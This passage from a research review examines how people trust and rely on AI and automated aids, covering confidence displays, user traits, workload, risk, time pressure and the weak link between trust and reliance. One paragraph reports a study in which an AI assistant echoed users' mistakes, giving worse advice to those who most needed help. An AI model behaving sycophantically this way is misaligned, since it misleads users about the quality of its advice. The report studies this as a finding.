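Participants most often wanted to ask the chatbot that appealed to their values but recommended the opposite decision. It received 40% of choices, compared with 31% for the chatbot that matched both their values and their supposed decision, and 29% for the one that matched only the decision. Park and colleagues suggest that people may like to hear an alternative argued from their own values.

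However, participants never said what they would do themselves. A kind person might well prefer to stay home, and then the "opposite" advice would match both the person's decision and their reasons. The preference also disappeared when participants chose among the same chatbots for new tasks, without seeing how each would handle them. The share of choices for none of the three rose with the chatbot's independence, from 12% when it would only give advice to 27% when it would draft a message and 38% when it would act on the user's behalf.

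These dilemmas have no correct answers, so the study cannot show whether people make better or worse decisions when given reasons that fit their values. In medical or financial questions, where some answers are better than others, shared values are little evidence that an adviser has its facts right.

### Stated confidence

People can read a confidence figure faster than an explanation, and they respond to it. Participants in Warren and colleagues' experiment used 63% of the verdicts with a stated certainty above 50%, and 47% of those with a lower figure. Favouring the high-certainty verdicts could not improve their decisions, because the experimenters had made certainty unrelated to whether the verdict was correct. The percentages may also have confused people. One verdict of "false" had a stated certainty of 31%, and since the only alternative was "true", a reader could reasonably conclude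 that the claim was probably true.

In an experiment by Fügener and colleagues, which Schemmer and colleagues summarise, people identified dog breeds with an AI's help. They were right 80.1% of the time when they saw the AI's confidence ratings and 79.9% of the time when they did not. Seeing the ratings made them follow and trust the AI less. Bansal and colleagues found explanations no better than confidence ratings, which take much less effort to produce and read.

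An AI's stated confidence, even when it is informative, helps only if the user has a better way to answer the questions the AI is unsure about. Suppose an AI answers 100 questions, marking 50 answers "sure" and 50 "unsure", and 47 of the "sure" answers and 33 of the "unsure" ones are right. A user who accepts every answer gets 80 right. A user who accepts only the "sure" answers and works out the rest alone gets about 85 right if they can answer 75% of the remaining questions correctly, but only 77 if they can answer 60%.

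A language model's answer can also express uncertainty in words. According to Warren and colleagues, earlier research found that opening an answer with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but..." can reduce over-reliance. But if such phrases appeared equally often before right and wrong answers, they would also discourage people from following good advice.

Explaining the model's uncertainty at length has not yet been shown to work better. In Warren and colleagues' own experiment, participants used 32% of the wrong verdicts after reading why the model was certain or uncertain, 39% after reading an explanation of the verdict, and 36% after reading neither. These differences were not significant. Some participants found the explanations of uncertainty confusing, possibly because a single explanation could list both evidence that raised the model's certainty and evidence that lowered it.

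## Differences between users

Radiologists differ in how much they trust the same alert with the same heat map. In the hospital study, some rejected far more of the software's alerts than others did. Most of the facts about a person that researchers have studied predict trust only weakly, so they would be little help to a hospital that wanted to know in advance whom to encourage and whom to warn. The strongest predictors are opinions that may overlap with trust itself.

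### Which characteristics go with trust in AI

Yu pooled correlations between trust in AI and many characteristics of the user. A positive figure for gender means that women trust AI more.

| Characteristic | Results | Corrected correlation, ρ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable attitude to technology | 8 | 0.65 | 0.37 to 0.93 |
| Favourable attitude to AI | 20 | 0.25 | 0.13 to 0.36 |
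| Propensity to trust | 12 | 0.25 | 0.09 to 0.41 |
| Experience with AI | 24 | 0.20 | 0.09 to 0.31 |
| Emotional stability | 6 | 0.11 | 0.06 to 0.17 |
| Agreeableness | 5 | 0.10 | 0.06 to 0.15 |
| Experience with the task | 10 | 0.08 | 0.00 to 0.16 |
| Gender | 17 | 0.04 | −0.01 to 0.10 |
| Education | 8 | 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.13 |
| Age | 22 | −0.01 | −0.07 to 0.04 |

If both scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.25 means that, of two people picked at random, the one with the greater propensity to trust will also trust the AI more about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A correlation of 0.10 gives 53%, and one of 0.65 gives 73%. The relationships also vary between studies. For propensity to trust, the 80% credibility interval runs from −0.09 to 0.58.

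Oddly, trust in AI is more closely related to liking technology in general than to liking AI. The figure for attitude to AI is an average of very different results. It was 0.77 in three studies of robots, with a total of only 213 participants, and 0.12 in eight studies of AI without a body or a distinct identity. Both attitude figures therefore depend heavily on which studies measured each attitude.

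People usually answer the questions about attitudes and trust in one sitting, which can raise the correlation even if the questions have nothing in common. For example, some people tend to choose high numbers whatever the question. If that habit accounts for a fifth of the variation in scores on each of two questionnaires, the scores will correlate at 0.20 for that reason alone. A good mood or a wish to seem consistent could have a similar effect.

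Other research suggests that how researchers measure users' traits matters. *A Bayesian meta-analysis of the association between AI literacy and self-efficacy* (Wan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) pooled 36 studies of university students and found a correlation of 0.495 between knowledge of AI and belief in one's own abilities. The correlation was higher when researchers used self-rating questionnaires they had written or assembled themselves than when they tested what students knew. Earlier work on robots is similarly divided about whether attitudes predict trust. *More Than a Feeling* (Miller, Kraus and colleagues, 2021) describes one study that found a strong link between trust and self-reported negative attitudes, and another that found no link between trust and implicit attitudes, which researchers infer without asking for opinions directly.

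### Trust before and during use

Propensity to trust should matter most at the first encounter, when people know little about the machine. Miller and colleagues tested this by having a humanoid household robot approach each participant twice. Participants reported their anxiety, their trust, and how close the robot could come before they felt uncomfortable. Anxiety partly accounted for the link between propensity to trust and initial trust in the robot, which suggests that people who generally trust automation are calmer when they meet a new robot and take that calm as a reason to trust it. But the researchers did not assign anxiety at random, so distrust of the robot may also have made people anxious.

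Miller and colleagues also describe earlier work in which trust depended less on feelings and more on a system's performance as people gained experience with it. This fits the story experiment by McGrath and colleagues, in which people's propensity to trust correlated with their trust in a diagnosis app that worked well but not in one that failed. A trusting disposition evidently has little effect on trust in a system once people know that it performs badly.

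### Perfect or broken

Some people may believe that a machine is either perfect or broken, which researchers call the perfect automation schema. *Construction and validation of an updated perfect automation schema (uPAS) scale* (Gibson, Capiola and colleagues, 2023) describes it as high initial expectations combined with low forgiveness after a failure. The first questionnaire for it, in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*, has separate scores for high expectations and all-or-none thinking.

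If a user believes that an aid is either never wrong or no better than a coin toss, a single error rules out the first possibility, and no number of later successes can restore it. Abandoning the aid is then a logical response to a mistaken belief.

In three studies, one of them with F-16 pilots who used a system for avoiding collisions with the ground, people with higher expectations of automation trusted it more, but all-or-none thinking showed no such relationship. High expectations are hard to tell apart from propensity to trust, so all-or-none thinking is the distinctive part of the theory, and it has the weaker support. These studies don't settle the question, because all-or-none thinking should reduce trust only after an error. A better test would compare each person's trust just before and just after an error. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues note in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*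 that recent research has contradicted earlier evidence for the schema.

### Age, gender and country

An average close to zero can hide opposite results. In Yu's data, older people reported slightly less trust than younger people in 14 questionnaire results (−0.06, confidence interval −0.11 to 0.00) but showed more trust in six behavioural results (0.13, confidence interval 0.03 to 0.24). Women reported slightly more trust than men (0.09) but did not show more in their behaviour (−0.03).

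Yu's test found no significant difference between questionnaire and behavioural measures, so the pattern for age may not be real. The two kinds of measure also come mostly from different studies of different machines, and the type of machine might explain some of the difference. Older people trusted AI that appears as a character, such as a chatbot, more than younger people did (0.15), but trusted AI without any such identity less (−0.06). If the pattern is real, an older user who expresses doubts about a system may still follow its advice, perhaps because working without it takes more effort.

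Recent surveys disagree about age as well. In *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of how the public perceives AI, older people trusted AI more than younger people did, but in *CompanionSim* (2026), a study of AI companions, older raters rated their trust slightly lower. In the 2025 study, non-white people, especially Black people, also trusted AI more than white people did, and women trusted it less than men did. Surveys often ask about AI in general, while most experiments ask about one system, so women could be warier of AI in general without trusting a particular system less.

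Groups with similar average trust may also trust for different reasons. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) examined people's use of chatbots for emotional support. Confidence in the chatbot's privacy was more closely linked to trust among women (a coefficient of 0.52) than among men (0.37). Human-likeness was linked to trust among the two younger age groups (0.18 and 0.23) but hardly at all among the oldest (0.03). But *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a large experiment, found no clear pattern by age, gender or ethnicity in how people responded to changes in search results. *Does the domain of technology impact user trust* (Pak, 2017) compared young adults, military personnel and older adults, and found that the differences between them depended on the type of technology, its reliability, and whether it supplied information or made decisions.

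Differences between countries can be larger than differences between age groups. In *CompanionSim*, raters from Nigeria scored about 0.53 higher on trust than raters from the baseline country, and raters from India scored 0.26 to 0.29 higher. A 40-year age difference corresponded to a difference of 0.24 to 0.30. However, people in some countries may simply choose higher numbers on rating scales, and raters recruited online may not be typical of their country.

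### Personality

Psychologists commonly describe personality with five traits: extroversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness to experience and neuroticism (the opposite of emotional stability). *A Meta-Analysis of Human Personality and Robot Acceptance in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, Essenmacher and colleagues, 2021) pooled 26 studies with 1,611 participants. Acceptance is broader than trust and includes enjoying a robot, finding it useful and intending to use it. On average, acceptance correlated with extroversion (0.25), openness (0.24) and agreeableness (0.20), but practically not at all with conscientiousness (−0.02) or neuroticism (0.03).

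They also report an overall correlation of 0.14 between "personality" and acceptance. This number has little meaning because personality, unlike extroversion, is not a single trait that people can have more or less of.

Yu's correlations for extroversion (0.11) and openness (0.04) are much lower. Sociable people may be particularly receptive to a robot that moves and talks in front of them, but the difference is probably also due to study size. The 18 robot studies of extroversion averaged about 45 participants, compared with about 370 in Yu's five. Small studies produce more extreme results by chance, and Esterwood and colleagues found signs that researchers were more likely to publish the positive ones.

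Small studies can also miss real effects. *A Systematic Review of Human and Robot Personality in Health Care* describes one study of 114 people that found extroverts more accepting of robots, and two others, with 11 and 17 people, that found no significant effect. If the true correlation were 0.25, the study of 114 people would have had about a 77% chance of detecting it, compared with 11% for the study of 11 people and 16% for the study of 17. The results may therefore not conflict.

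The same caution applies to the regional results. Esterwood and colleagues found an average correlation between personality and acceptance of 0.32 in Europe, 0.31 in Asia and 0.05 in North America. They report that personality predicted acceptance in Europe but not in Asia, but the Asian figure came from only three studies, so its confidence interval was too wide to exclude zero.

Researchers have more recently studied attachment style, which is how a person typically relates to others in close relationships. People high in attachment anxiety fear rejection, while people high in attachment avoidance are uncomfortable with closeness. In *Who Listens to AI?* (Shu, Jia and He, 2026), 196 people estimated someone's body weight from a photograph, saw advice from a human or an AI, and estimated again. People with more attachment anxiety moved further towards the AI's advice, but not towards a human's.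 Avoidance made no clear difference to whose advice people preferred.

In a second experiment, with 248 people, Shu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to prompts that put them in an anxious, avoidant or secure frame of mind. Anxiety again increased the use of AI advice. This is stronger causal evidence than most personality research provides, although the prompts created a passing state rather than a lasting style. Shu and colleagues suggest that AI appeals to anxious people because it cannot reject them. That would be a poor reason to rely on AI, since it has nothing to do with whether the advice is right.

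### Expertise

Specialists may have good reason to overrule a machine, because they have knowledge it lacks. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people recruited online. Participants sometimes had advice from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, when judging whether tutors had praised students effectively. The researchers selected the cases so that the advice was right 80% of the time. The reported accuracy and error rates imply the following results when participants saw the AI's answer without an explanation.

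| Share of correct judgments | Tutors alone | Tutors with AI | Lay people alone | Lay people with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases where the AI was right | 75% | 79% | 78% | 87% |
| Cases where the AI was wrong | 48% | 34% | 46% | 25% |
| All cases | 70% | 70% | 71% | 74% |

The lay people gained more from good advice and lost more from bad advice. Because good advice was four times as common, they did better overall. Accepting all the advice would have given 80% accuracy, higher than either group achieved.

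Without the AI, the tutors were no more accurate than the lay people, so their training gave them little basis for overruling it here. They were also much younger (22 on average, compared with 39), which could explain some of the difference. Lay people did better overall, but they did not benefit significantly more from the AI (p = 0.34).

In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore found that professionals who regularly made forecasts gave less weight to an algorithm's advice than lay people did, which made them less accurate. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject advice they should have accepted. Discounting advice reduces accuracy when specialists are less accurate than the machine. But a specialist who is right 90% of the time should usually overrule an AI that is right 80% of the time, unless the specialist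 has reason to think the case is an exception.

### Knowing how AI works

The seven studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) mostly found that people who know less about AI want to use it more. Tully et al. also asked four groups to predict the relationship, and 64% to 74% of each group expected the opposite.

In one study, 234 students took a 25-question test on AI and then rated how much they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (submitting its text unchanged). Each extra correct answer was associated with a rating 0.05 points lower, so a student with 20 correct answers would give a rating about a quarter of a point below that of a student with 15. Tully and colleagues argue that AI seems more magical to people who do not know how it works, particularly when it does something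 that appears to require human qualities such as humour or empathy. In their last study, however, people who knew more about AI were more willing to use it for tasks that do not appear to require such qualities.

People who are more interested in using AI do not necessarily trust it more. In another of the studies, with 1,000 participants, people who scored lower on the test were slightly more interested in using AI, even though they considered it less capable and feared it more.

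Tully and colleagues also compared 27 countries. In countries with twice the AI knowledge score, agreement with favourable statements about AI was about 6 percentage points lower, or about 4 points lower after adjusting for life expectancy, education and income. The relationship also held for the single statement about trusting companies that use AI. But the score is based on measures such as AI-related jobs, programming activity and online courses, so it may reflect the size of a country's AI workforce more than what ordinary citizens know.

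Tested and self-rated knowledge of AI can relate to trust in opposite ways. In *CompanionSim*, raters who considered themselves more expert in AI reported more trust. Someone who is comfortable with AI may rate both their own expertise and the AI highly without knowing much about its weaknesses.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested more directly whether learning about AI changes people's trust in it. It had 141 people role-play a language model going through training, while a control group of 133 did another activity. The role-play group then rated their AI literacy higher (55.2 against 51.4). But trust fell by similar amounts in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 in the role-play group and from 4.91 to 4.54 in the control group. Both activities covered AI's limitations, which may have affected trust more than the role-play group's additional knowledge did.

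Training can also change how people use AI. After a short workshop described in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), middle-school students accepted fewer vague prompts for a language model and asked more follow-up questions than a control group. However, the trained students were not clearly better at telling vague prompts from good ones, so they may have become more cautious in general.

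A user's knowledge can affect the quality of the AI's advice. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), 60 people ranked items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. People whose first rankings were worse received worse advice, because the assistant tended to repeat their errors. Training in prompt writing reduced this but did not eliminate it. A single accuracy figure for the assistant would therefore mislead the people who most needed its help about how far to trust it.

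## Workload, risk and other people

A radiologist may treat the same alert differently on a quiet morning than at the end of an overloaded shift. Researchers call influences like workload environmental, situational or contextual. These influences include the number and difficulty of a person's tasks, the time available, the consequences of an error, how a team divides its work, colleagues' opinions and the organisation's rules.

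This group of factors has the least pooled evidence of the three. The 2011 meta-analysis of trust in robots had only four or five studies of the environment, and the 2016 one on automation had too few to pool. Yu averaged 195 results on features of AI and 168 on features of the user, but only 35 on social influence and the complexity, risk and uncertainty of the task. Leadership, organisational culture and company policy had fewer than three results each. It is harder for an experimenter to change a hospital's rules or put a volunteer in real danger than to change a robot's voice or record a participant's age.

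### Averages close to zero

Yu found that trust in AI had almost no average relationship with three features of the task, but a strong relationship with social influence (perceived approval from others).

| Factor | Results | People | Corrected correlation, ρ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social influence | 9 | 3,497 | 0.57 | 0.49 to 0.65 |
| Task complexity | 4 | 1,041 | 0.04 | −0.07 to 0.15 |
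| Risk | 18 | 10,779 | 0.03 | −0.07 to 0.13 |
| Uncertainty | 4 | 754 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.00 |

The average correlation between risk and trust is near zero, probably because risk raises trust in some settings and lowers it in others. The 80% credibility interval runs from −0.23 to 0.29. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, about 36% are above 0.10 and 26% are below −0.10.

Yu's definition of risk helps explain the spread because it combines threats to privacy, the consequences of errors and the amount at stake. People who already distrust an AI probably see more risk to their privacy, which would produce a negative correlation. A larger amount at stake could push trust either way. The setting also seems to matter. The correlation was 0.59 in three offline studies with 220 people in total, and 0.02 in 14 online studies, which supplied about 96% of participants. Three small studies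 cannot establish that risk raises trust when people encounter a system in person, but we can infer almost nothing about in-person encounters from the overall average.

The figure for uncertainty looks wrong. With about 190 people per study, chance should make correlations vary by about 0.07 in either direction, yet the four results are practically identical. They may not be separate measurements, or someone may have entered them as zero because the original papers reported no significant effect. The results for complexity look more normal and agree fairly well, so complexity may have only a small effect on trust, though there are only four results.

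### Four kinds of vulnerability

Definitions of trust usually mention vulnerability, but few experiments examine it directly. *A Meta Analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human Robot Interaction*, by McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), tried to fill this gap. They searched for studies published between January 2011 and June 2020, screened 5,309 records and kept 21 studies with 36 effect sizes. They sorted the studies by what participants stood to lose. The intervals below are calculated from their standard errors.

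| Situation | Average effect on trust, g | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The user needs the robot to complete a task and doubts its competence | 0.49 | 0.24 to 0.74 |
| The robot asks for personal information | 0.26 | −0.13 to 0.65 |
| The user could lose money in an economic game | 0.26 | −0.01 to 0.53 |
| The user is close to a large, heavy robot | 0.13 | −0.44 to 0.70 |

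The average across all four was 0.33. McKenna and colleagues tested the categories with two multilevel models. In the first, they compared the categories with one another and found no significant difference (p = 0.53). In the second, they compared each category with zero, and only the first category was clearly above it. They conclude that designers should concentrate on robots' performance, and that robots have more trouble earning trust when they are heavy or ask for personal information. But the first model does not support treating the categories differently. An effect can be significant in one category and not in another even if its true size is the same in both.

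Another limitation is that these averages measure the effect of whatever the researchers changed while people were in a vulnerable situation, such as a robot's voice, gaze or remarks, rather than the effect of vulnerability itself. In the first category, only one comparison was between a robot with a learning algorithm and one without, and McKenna and colleagues excluded it as an outlier (g = 3.03), so the remaining results are poor evidence about performance. McKenna and colleagues also excluded the two most negative results in the data, −0.59 and −0.99, both from one study of a large home-help robot. Including them would probably have made the average for heavy robots negative.

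### Raising the stakes

To test how vulnerability affects trust, researchers have to keep the machine the same and change what the person could lose. *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) came closer to this. Forty people used a simulated self-driving car and could watch videos as long as they stayed ready to take over. The first drive was in sunshine. In the second, it rained heavily, the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times, and participants believed that half their pay depended on the drive.

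Average trust fell from 5.72 to 3.77 on a seven-point scale. Participants took control 3.3 times per drive instead of 1.3, and spent 27% of the time looking at the videos instead of 42%. Trust and behaviour changed together, but risk may not have caused all of the change. The swerves were signs of worse performance by the automation, which is a reason to trust it less in any weather. The researchers also told participants that each drive used a different version of the system. The earlier experiments that Ebinger and colleagues review had mixed results. In one decision task, people relied less on automated suggestions when errors had worse consequences, but in another experiment, reliance on navigation advice did not drop in riskier situations.

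Paying people for accuracy does not reliably make them more careful with AI advice. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants with access to AI almost stopped admitting ignorance, even though the advice was usually wrong. When correct answers earned money, they consulted the AI less, answered more accurately and admitted ignorance somewhat more often, though still far less often than people without AI.

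In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) had 302 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with AI advice that was wrong half the time. Each correct answer earned 50 cents, and in one condition each wrong answer cost 80 cents. With this penalty, participants were somewhat worse at sticking to a correct first answer when the AI disagreed, by 6% without an explanation and 8% with a written one. The researchers had expected the penalty to improve people's use of the advice. People judge such reviews correctly only about 55% of the time, so the threat of a loss may have made them doubt themselves more than the AI.

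### Busy people and automation

People's use of a system depends both on how much they trust it and on how well they could do without it. Suppose a pilot believes that an automatic controller keeps the fuel tanks at the right level 70% of the time. With little else to do, she manages 90% by hand and leaves the controller off. When she also has to track a target and answer the radio, she manages only 50%, so she switches it on, though her trust in it hasn't changed. A change in self-confidence alone can therefore change whether someone uses a system. Patton (2023) studied self-confidence alongside trust in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*.

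Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) found a similar pattern in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, a report from the US Army's aeromedical laboratory. In four five-minute simulator trials, 17 military aviators had to monitor a system, handle communications, track a target and manage resources at the same time. They could switch on automation for any task themselves, or accept a prompt that appeared when their performance slipped. The automation was 70% reliable in some trials and 90% in others.

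Neither the aviators' trust ratings nor the automation's reliability significantly predicted their use of it. Workload did predict whether they accepted a prompt to switch it on, with an average workload rating of 20.8 when they accepted and 15.9 when they did not. When they switched it on unprompted, the type of task mattered most. They did this in 59 of 68 cases for managing resources and 51 for tracking, but only 25 for communications and 24 for monitoring. Managing resources and tracking need continuous attention, so handing them over frees the most time.

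Aviators who used more automation performed better. Using it ten percentage points more was associated with scoring about one point higher on the task. But they did not find the work any easier, perhaps because they monitored the automation.

The study is too small to show that trust and use are unrelated. With 17 people, a single measurement has about a 21% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, although repeating the trial four times helps somewhat. Workload may not be why the aviators accepted prompts, because Ranes and colleagues relied on the aviators' own ratings of it. Changing the order of easy and hard periods made no significant difference to use, but both orders contained plenty of each.

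Workload and trust may also affect each other. According to *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, there is evidence that trust rises as tasks get harder. But in *Effects of automation trust in drivers' visual distraction during automation*, drivers with low trust reported more workload than those with high trust (4.88 against 4.24), possibly because they supervised the car more closely. If hard tasks raise trust while distrust makes tasks feel harder, the two effects could partly cancel out, even within one study. Yu's low figure for complexity may therefore understate its influence.

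Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026), in *Algorithm Reliance*, varied the workload of participants who recommended jokes to a stream of customers with a good algorithm, a poor one or none. Participants were more willing to take the algorithm's advice when customers arrived faster and when the algorithm was better. However, those with an algorithm worked faster than those without one only when customers arrived quickly and the algorithm was good, although everyone would have gained by speeding up. Advice saves time only if people stop deliberating over it. The University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?* reports that there were about 400 participants and that they were reluctant to use the advice for quick decisions.

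### Time pressure

People in a hurry have less time to check advice or find reasons to overrule it. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice and Keller, 2009), participants looked for targets in a simulated drone mission. Time pressure made them depend more on an automated aid. This greater dependence improved their performance when the aid was highly reliable and reduced it when the aid was poor. A follow-up, *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, explains that people with enough time tended to ignore the reliable aid, and so did worse than the aid would have done alone.

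Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, found no such benefit when people screened X-rays of luggage. Time pressure made decisions worse, and an aid reduced the harm only if its advice came after the person's own assessment. People working with the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

People may use automation more under time pressure without trusting it more. In an experiment by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, people planning simulated missile strikes used automation more often when time grew short, but did not significantly change how they solved the problem. The pressure came late in the mission, so practice may explain some of the increase. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports a similar pattern in pathology. Under time pressure, reliance on AI advice rose from 0.49 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, while participants'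 confidence in their estimates stayed almost the same (3.65 and 3.63 out of 5).

Rushing can also make people worse at telling good advice from bad. In another condition of the hotel-review experiment, participants had to answer within 30 seconds to earn the bonus. Those who saw written explanations became significantly less likely to correct their own mistakes when the AI was right, and less likely to keep their own correct answers when the AI was wrong. Participants took about 20 seconds per review, compared with 30 without a limit, so many seem to have hurried more than they needed to. Measuring only how often participants agreed with the AI could have hidden this effect, because the first kind of error lowers agreement and the second raises it.

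### Accountability and colleagues

People who have to answer for a decision might rely on a machine more, to share the blame, or less, because they alone will have to defend the result. Haduong and Smith describe a 2023 survey of managers by Gazit and colleagues, in which the pressure of responsibility overrode logical reasoning and made reliance on AI less appropriate. But the managers only reported how they would behave.

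The evidence on colleagues' opinions also comes mostly from questionnaires. Yu's correlation of 0.57 between social influence and trust is large and fairly consistent, with an 80% credibility interval from 0.44 to 0.71. But people who trust an AI may assume that others approve of it too. Colleagues also often use the same system, so if it works well, they will approve of it and the user will trust it without influencing each other. If the system's quality correlated at 0.75 with both colleagues' approval and the user's trust, this alone would produce a correlation of 0.56 between them (0.75 × 0.75).

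Yu cites more direct evidence from a 2024 study by Erengin and colleagues, who found that an employee's trust in an AI teammate depended significantly on how much a trustworthy human teammate trusted it. A respected radiologist's opinion of the lung-clot software might similarly spread through a department, whether or not that opinion is accurate.

Other people can also affect use without affecting trust. *Differences in Trust Between Human and Automated Decision Aids* notes that people often rely on automation or on another person, but not on both at once, so a radiologist with a colleague to consult may use the software less. Yu also cites research in which using AI led people's coworkers to see them as less competent and motivated. A radiologist who expects that reaction might avoid software she trusts. If a hospital requires the software, radiologists may use it even if they distrust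 it, so their use reveals little about their trust.

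## How closely reliance follows trust

In most experiments that measured both trust and reliance, the two were not closely related, so measuring one is not a safe substitute for measuring the other. Many researchers nonetheless assume that people who trust a machine more will rely on it more. Some count behaviour as trust. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, for example, calls compliance and reliance (in the narrow sense of accepting the aid's silence) "trust behaviors" and questionnaire answers "trust perception". Other researchers measure only trust ratings and draw conclusions about use.

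### Whether trusting people rely more

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the research and found that the average correlation between trust and reliance across people was "quite low". The first chapter of Patton's 2023 dissertation, an earlier version of the review, describes the search and lists the individual results. Patton searched Google Scholar, the journal *Human Factors* and the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society for papers on trust and dependence, compliance or reliance. Patton included only papers that measured trust with a questionnaire, at any point in the study, and measured behaviour as either use of the automation or agreement with it, leaving out those that reported only how accurate people were.

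The list contains 25 correlations from ten articles, ranging from −0.23 to 0.71. They average 0.15, or 0.17 when weighted by number of participants, though Patton gives the average as 0.15 in one place and as 0.13 and 0.11 in others. A correlation of 0.15 means trust accounts for about 2% of the variation in reliance. If two people were picked at random, the more trusting one would rely more about 55% of the time.

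A few articles dominate this average. One by Chien and colleagues supplies five of the correlations and half of the total sample, because the list appears to count its 360 participants three times. Another, on airport screening, supplies six correlations that average 0.02. Counting each article once raises the average to 0.23, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.4. The highest correlation, 0.71, comes from six people. In a sample that small, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in nine.

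Some studies outside the list found much closer links. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people used an automated aid's advice to decide how to avoid a collision. Trust correlated with compliance at 0.59 in one group and 0.67 in the other, though the study had only 42 participants. Love and colleagues describe a similar split in earlier research, where one study found a strong relationship while others found large differences between what people said and what they did. Schmitt and colleagues named this mismatch the "trust reliance paradox" after seeing it in people who answered comprehension questions with a chatbot's help. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular setting, but it gives no reason to assume a close link where nobody has measured it.

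### Whether better machines raise both

Improving a machine could raise everyone's trust and reliance even if more trusting people do not rely on it much more than others do. If a better version of the lung-clot software raised every radiologist's trust by one point and led each to accept 10% more of its alerts, trust and reliance would rise together. Yet the correlation between them could still be zero among radiologists using the same version.

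Patton and Wickens compared trust and reliance across experiments that varied how reliable the automation was. Higher reliability raised both, but it raised trust ratings twice as fast. That ratio depends on how one equates points on a rating scale with percentages of advice followed, so the finding that trust rose faster is more informative than the factor of two.

Reliance may reasonably rise more slowly than trust. As with the snow forecasts, someone who is less accurate than an aid and cannot tell which of its answers are wrong does best to follow them all, whether the aid is right 70% or 90% of the time. An improvement in the aid should therefore raise their trust without changing how often they follow it.

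Yu's meta-analysis shows a similar gap. The AI's performance correlated at 0.28 with trust measured as an attitude and at 0.14 with trust measured as behaviour. The average correlation between performance and trust was also much lower in experiments than in correlational studies, so the type of study could explain much of this gap if most of the behavioural results came from experiments.

Behaviour sometimes responds more than trust does. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, reliance rose among participants whose aid became more reliable during the experiment and fell among those whose aid became less reliable, but trust ratings did not change in either group. Participants answered before and after seeing the advice, which may have led them to judge it against their own performance.

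### Trust and where people look

Trust may also affect how closely people watch a machine. Patton averaged four correlations between trust and monitoring and got −0.14, so people who trusted more monitored slightly less. One of the four correlations was positive (0.35). Participants in that study had to click for extra information, which takes more effort than a glance, so Patton recalculated the average without it and got −0.31. Patton suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust. But the three remaining results come from only 41 people, and two of the three come from the same 35 drivers. If those 41 people were treated as a single sample, the 95% confidence interval would be about −0.56 to zero.

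*A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments that recorded eye movements. The experiments separately measured trust in the automation's performance, process and purpose, the three bases of trust that Lee and See describe. People with more trust in the automation's performance looked less often at the task it was handling. Trust in its process or purpose showed no such relationship. Sato and colleagues had noticed signs of this pattern in the data before they tested it formally, so it needs confirmation in new experiments.

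Being busy can also make people look at an automated task less. Patton describes an experiment by Zhang and Yang in which participants spent less time looking at the automated task as their workload rose, although their trust did not change. In another, by Karpinsky and colleagues, participants looked at it less even though their trust fell. Researchers could therefore misjudge trust if they infer it from monitoring during a demanding task.

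The meaning of a glance also depends on what the person is looking at. In *Investigating shifts in driver attention and trust*, 34 people drove a simulated car that could drive itself part of the time. Those with more trust looked at the displays inside the car sooner, longer and more often, especially at a tablet. Drivers who look at a screen may be watching the road less because they trust the car to handle it, which could explain the apparent conflict with Sato and colleagues' result.

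### Trust minus self-confidence

Time, effort and workload can change reliance without changing trust. Hoff and Bashir, whom Patton cites, also expect a weaker link between trust and reliance when people have little choice or can't tell how much the automation is helping them.

The best-known model of how trust leads to use also includes self-confidence, the user's confidence that they can do the task without help. Lee and Moray, who developed the model in the early 1990s, proposed that people use automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, and work manually when the reverse is true. Suppose four radiologists each rate their trust in an optional program and their self-confidence from 1 to 10, then decide whether to switch the program on.

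| Radiologist | Trust | Self-confidence | Trust minus self-confidence | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 9 | −1 | Off |
| B | 8 | 5 | +3 | On |
| C | 4 | 6 | −2 | Off |
| D | 4 | 2 | +2 | On |

One of the two trusting radiologists and one of the two distrustful ones use the program, so the correlation between trust and use is zero. But trust still affects each radiologist's decision. For example, if radiologist A's trust rose to 10, A would switch the program on.

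Studies by Riley and by de Vries and colleagues support the model. But Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback*, found that trust affected reliance while self-confidence did not, and that people with more self-confidence than trust sometimes still used the aid. Patton suggests that the results differ because the aid in this study was always present. Deciding whether to switch a system on may depend on different factors from deciding whether to accept its advice once it is running.

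### Patton's three experiments

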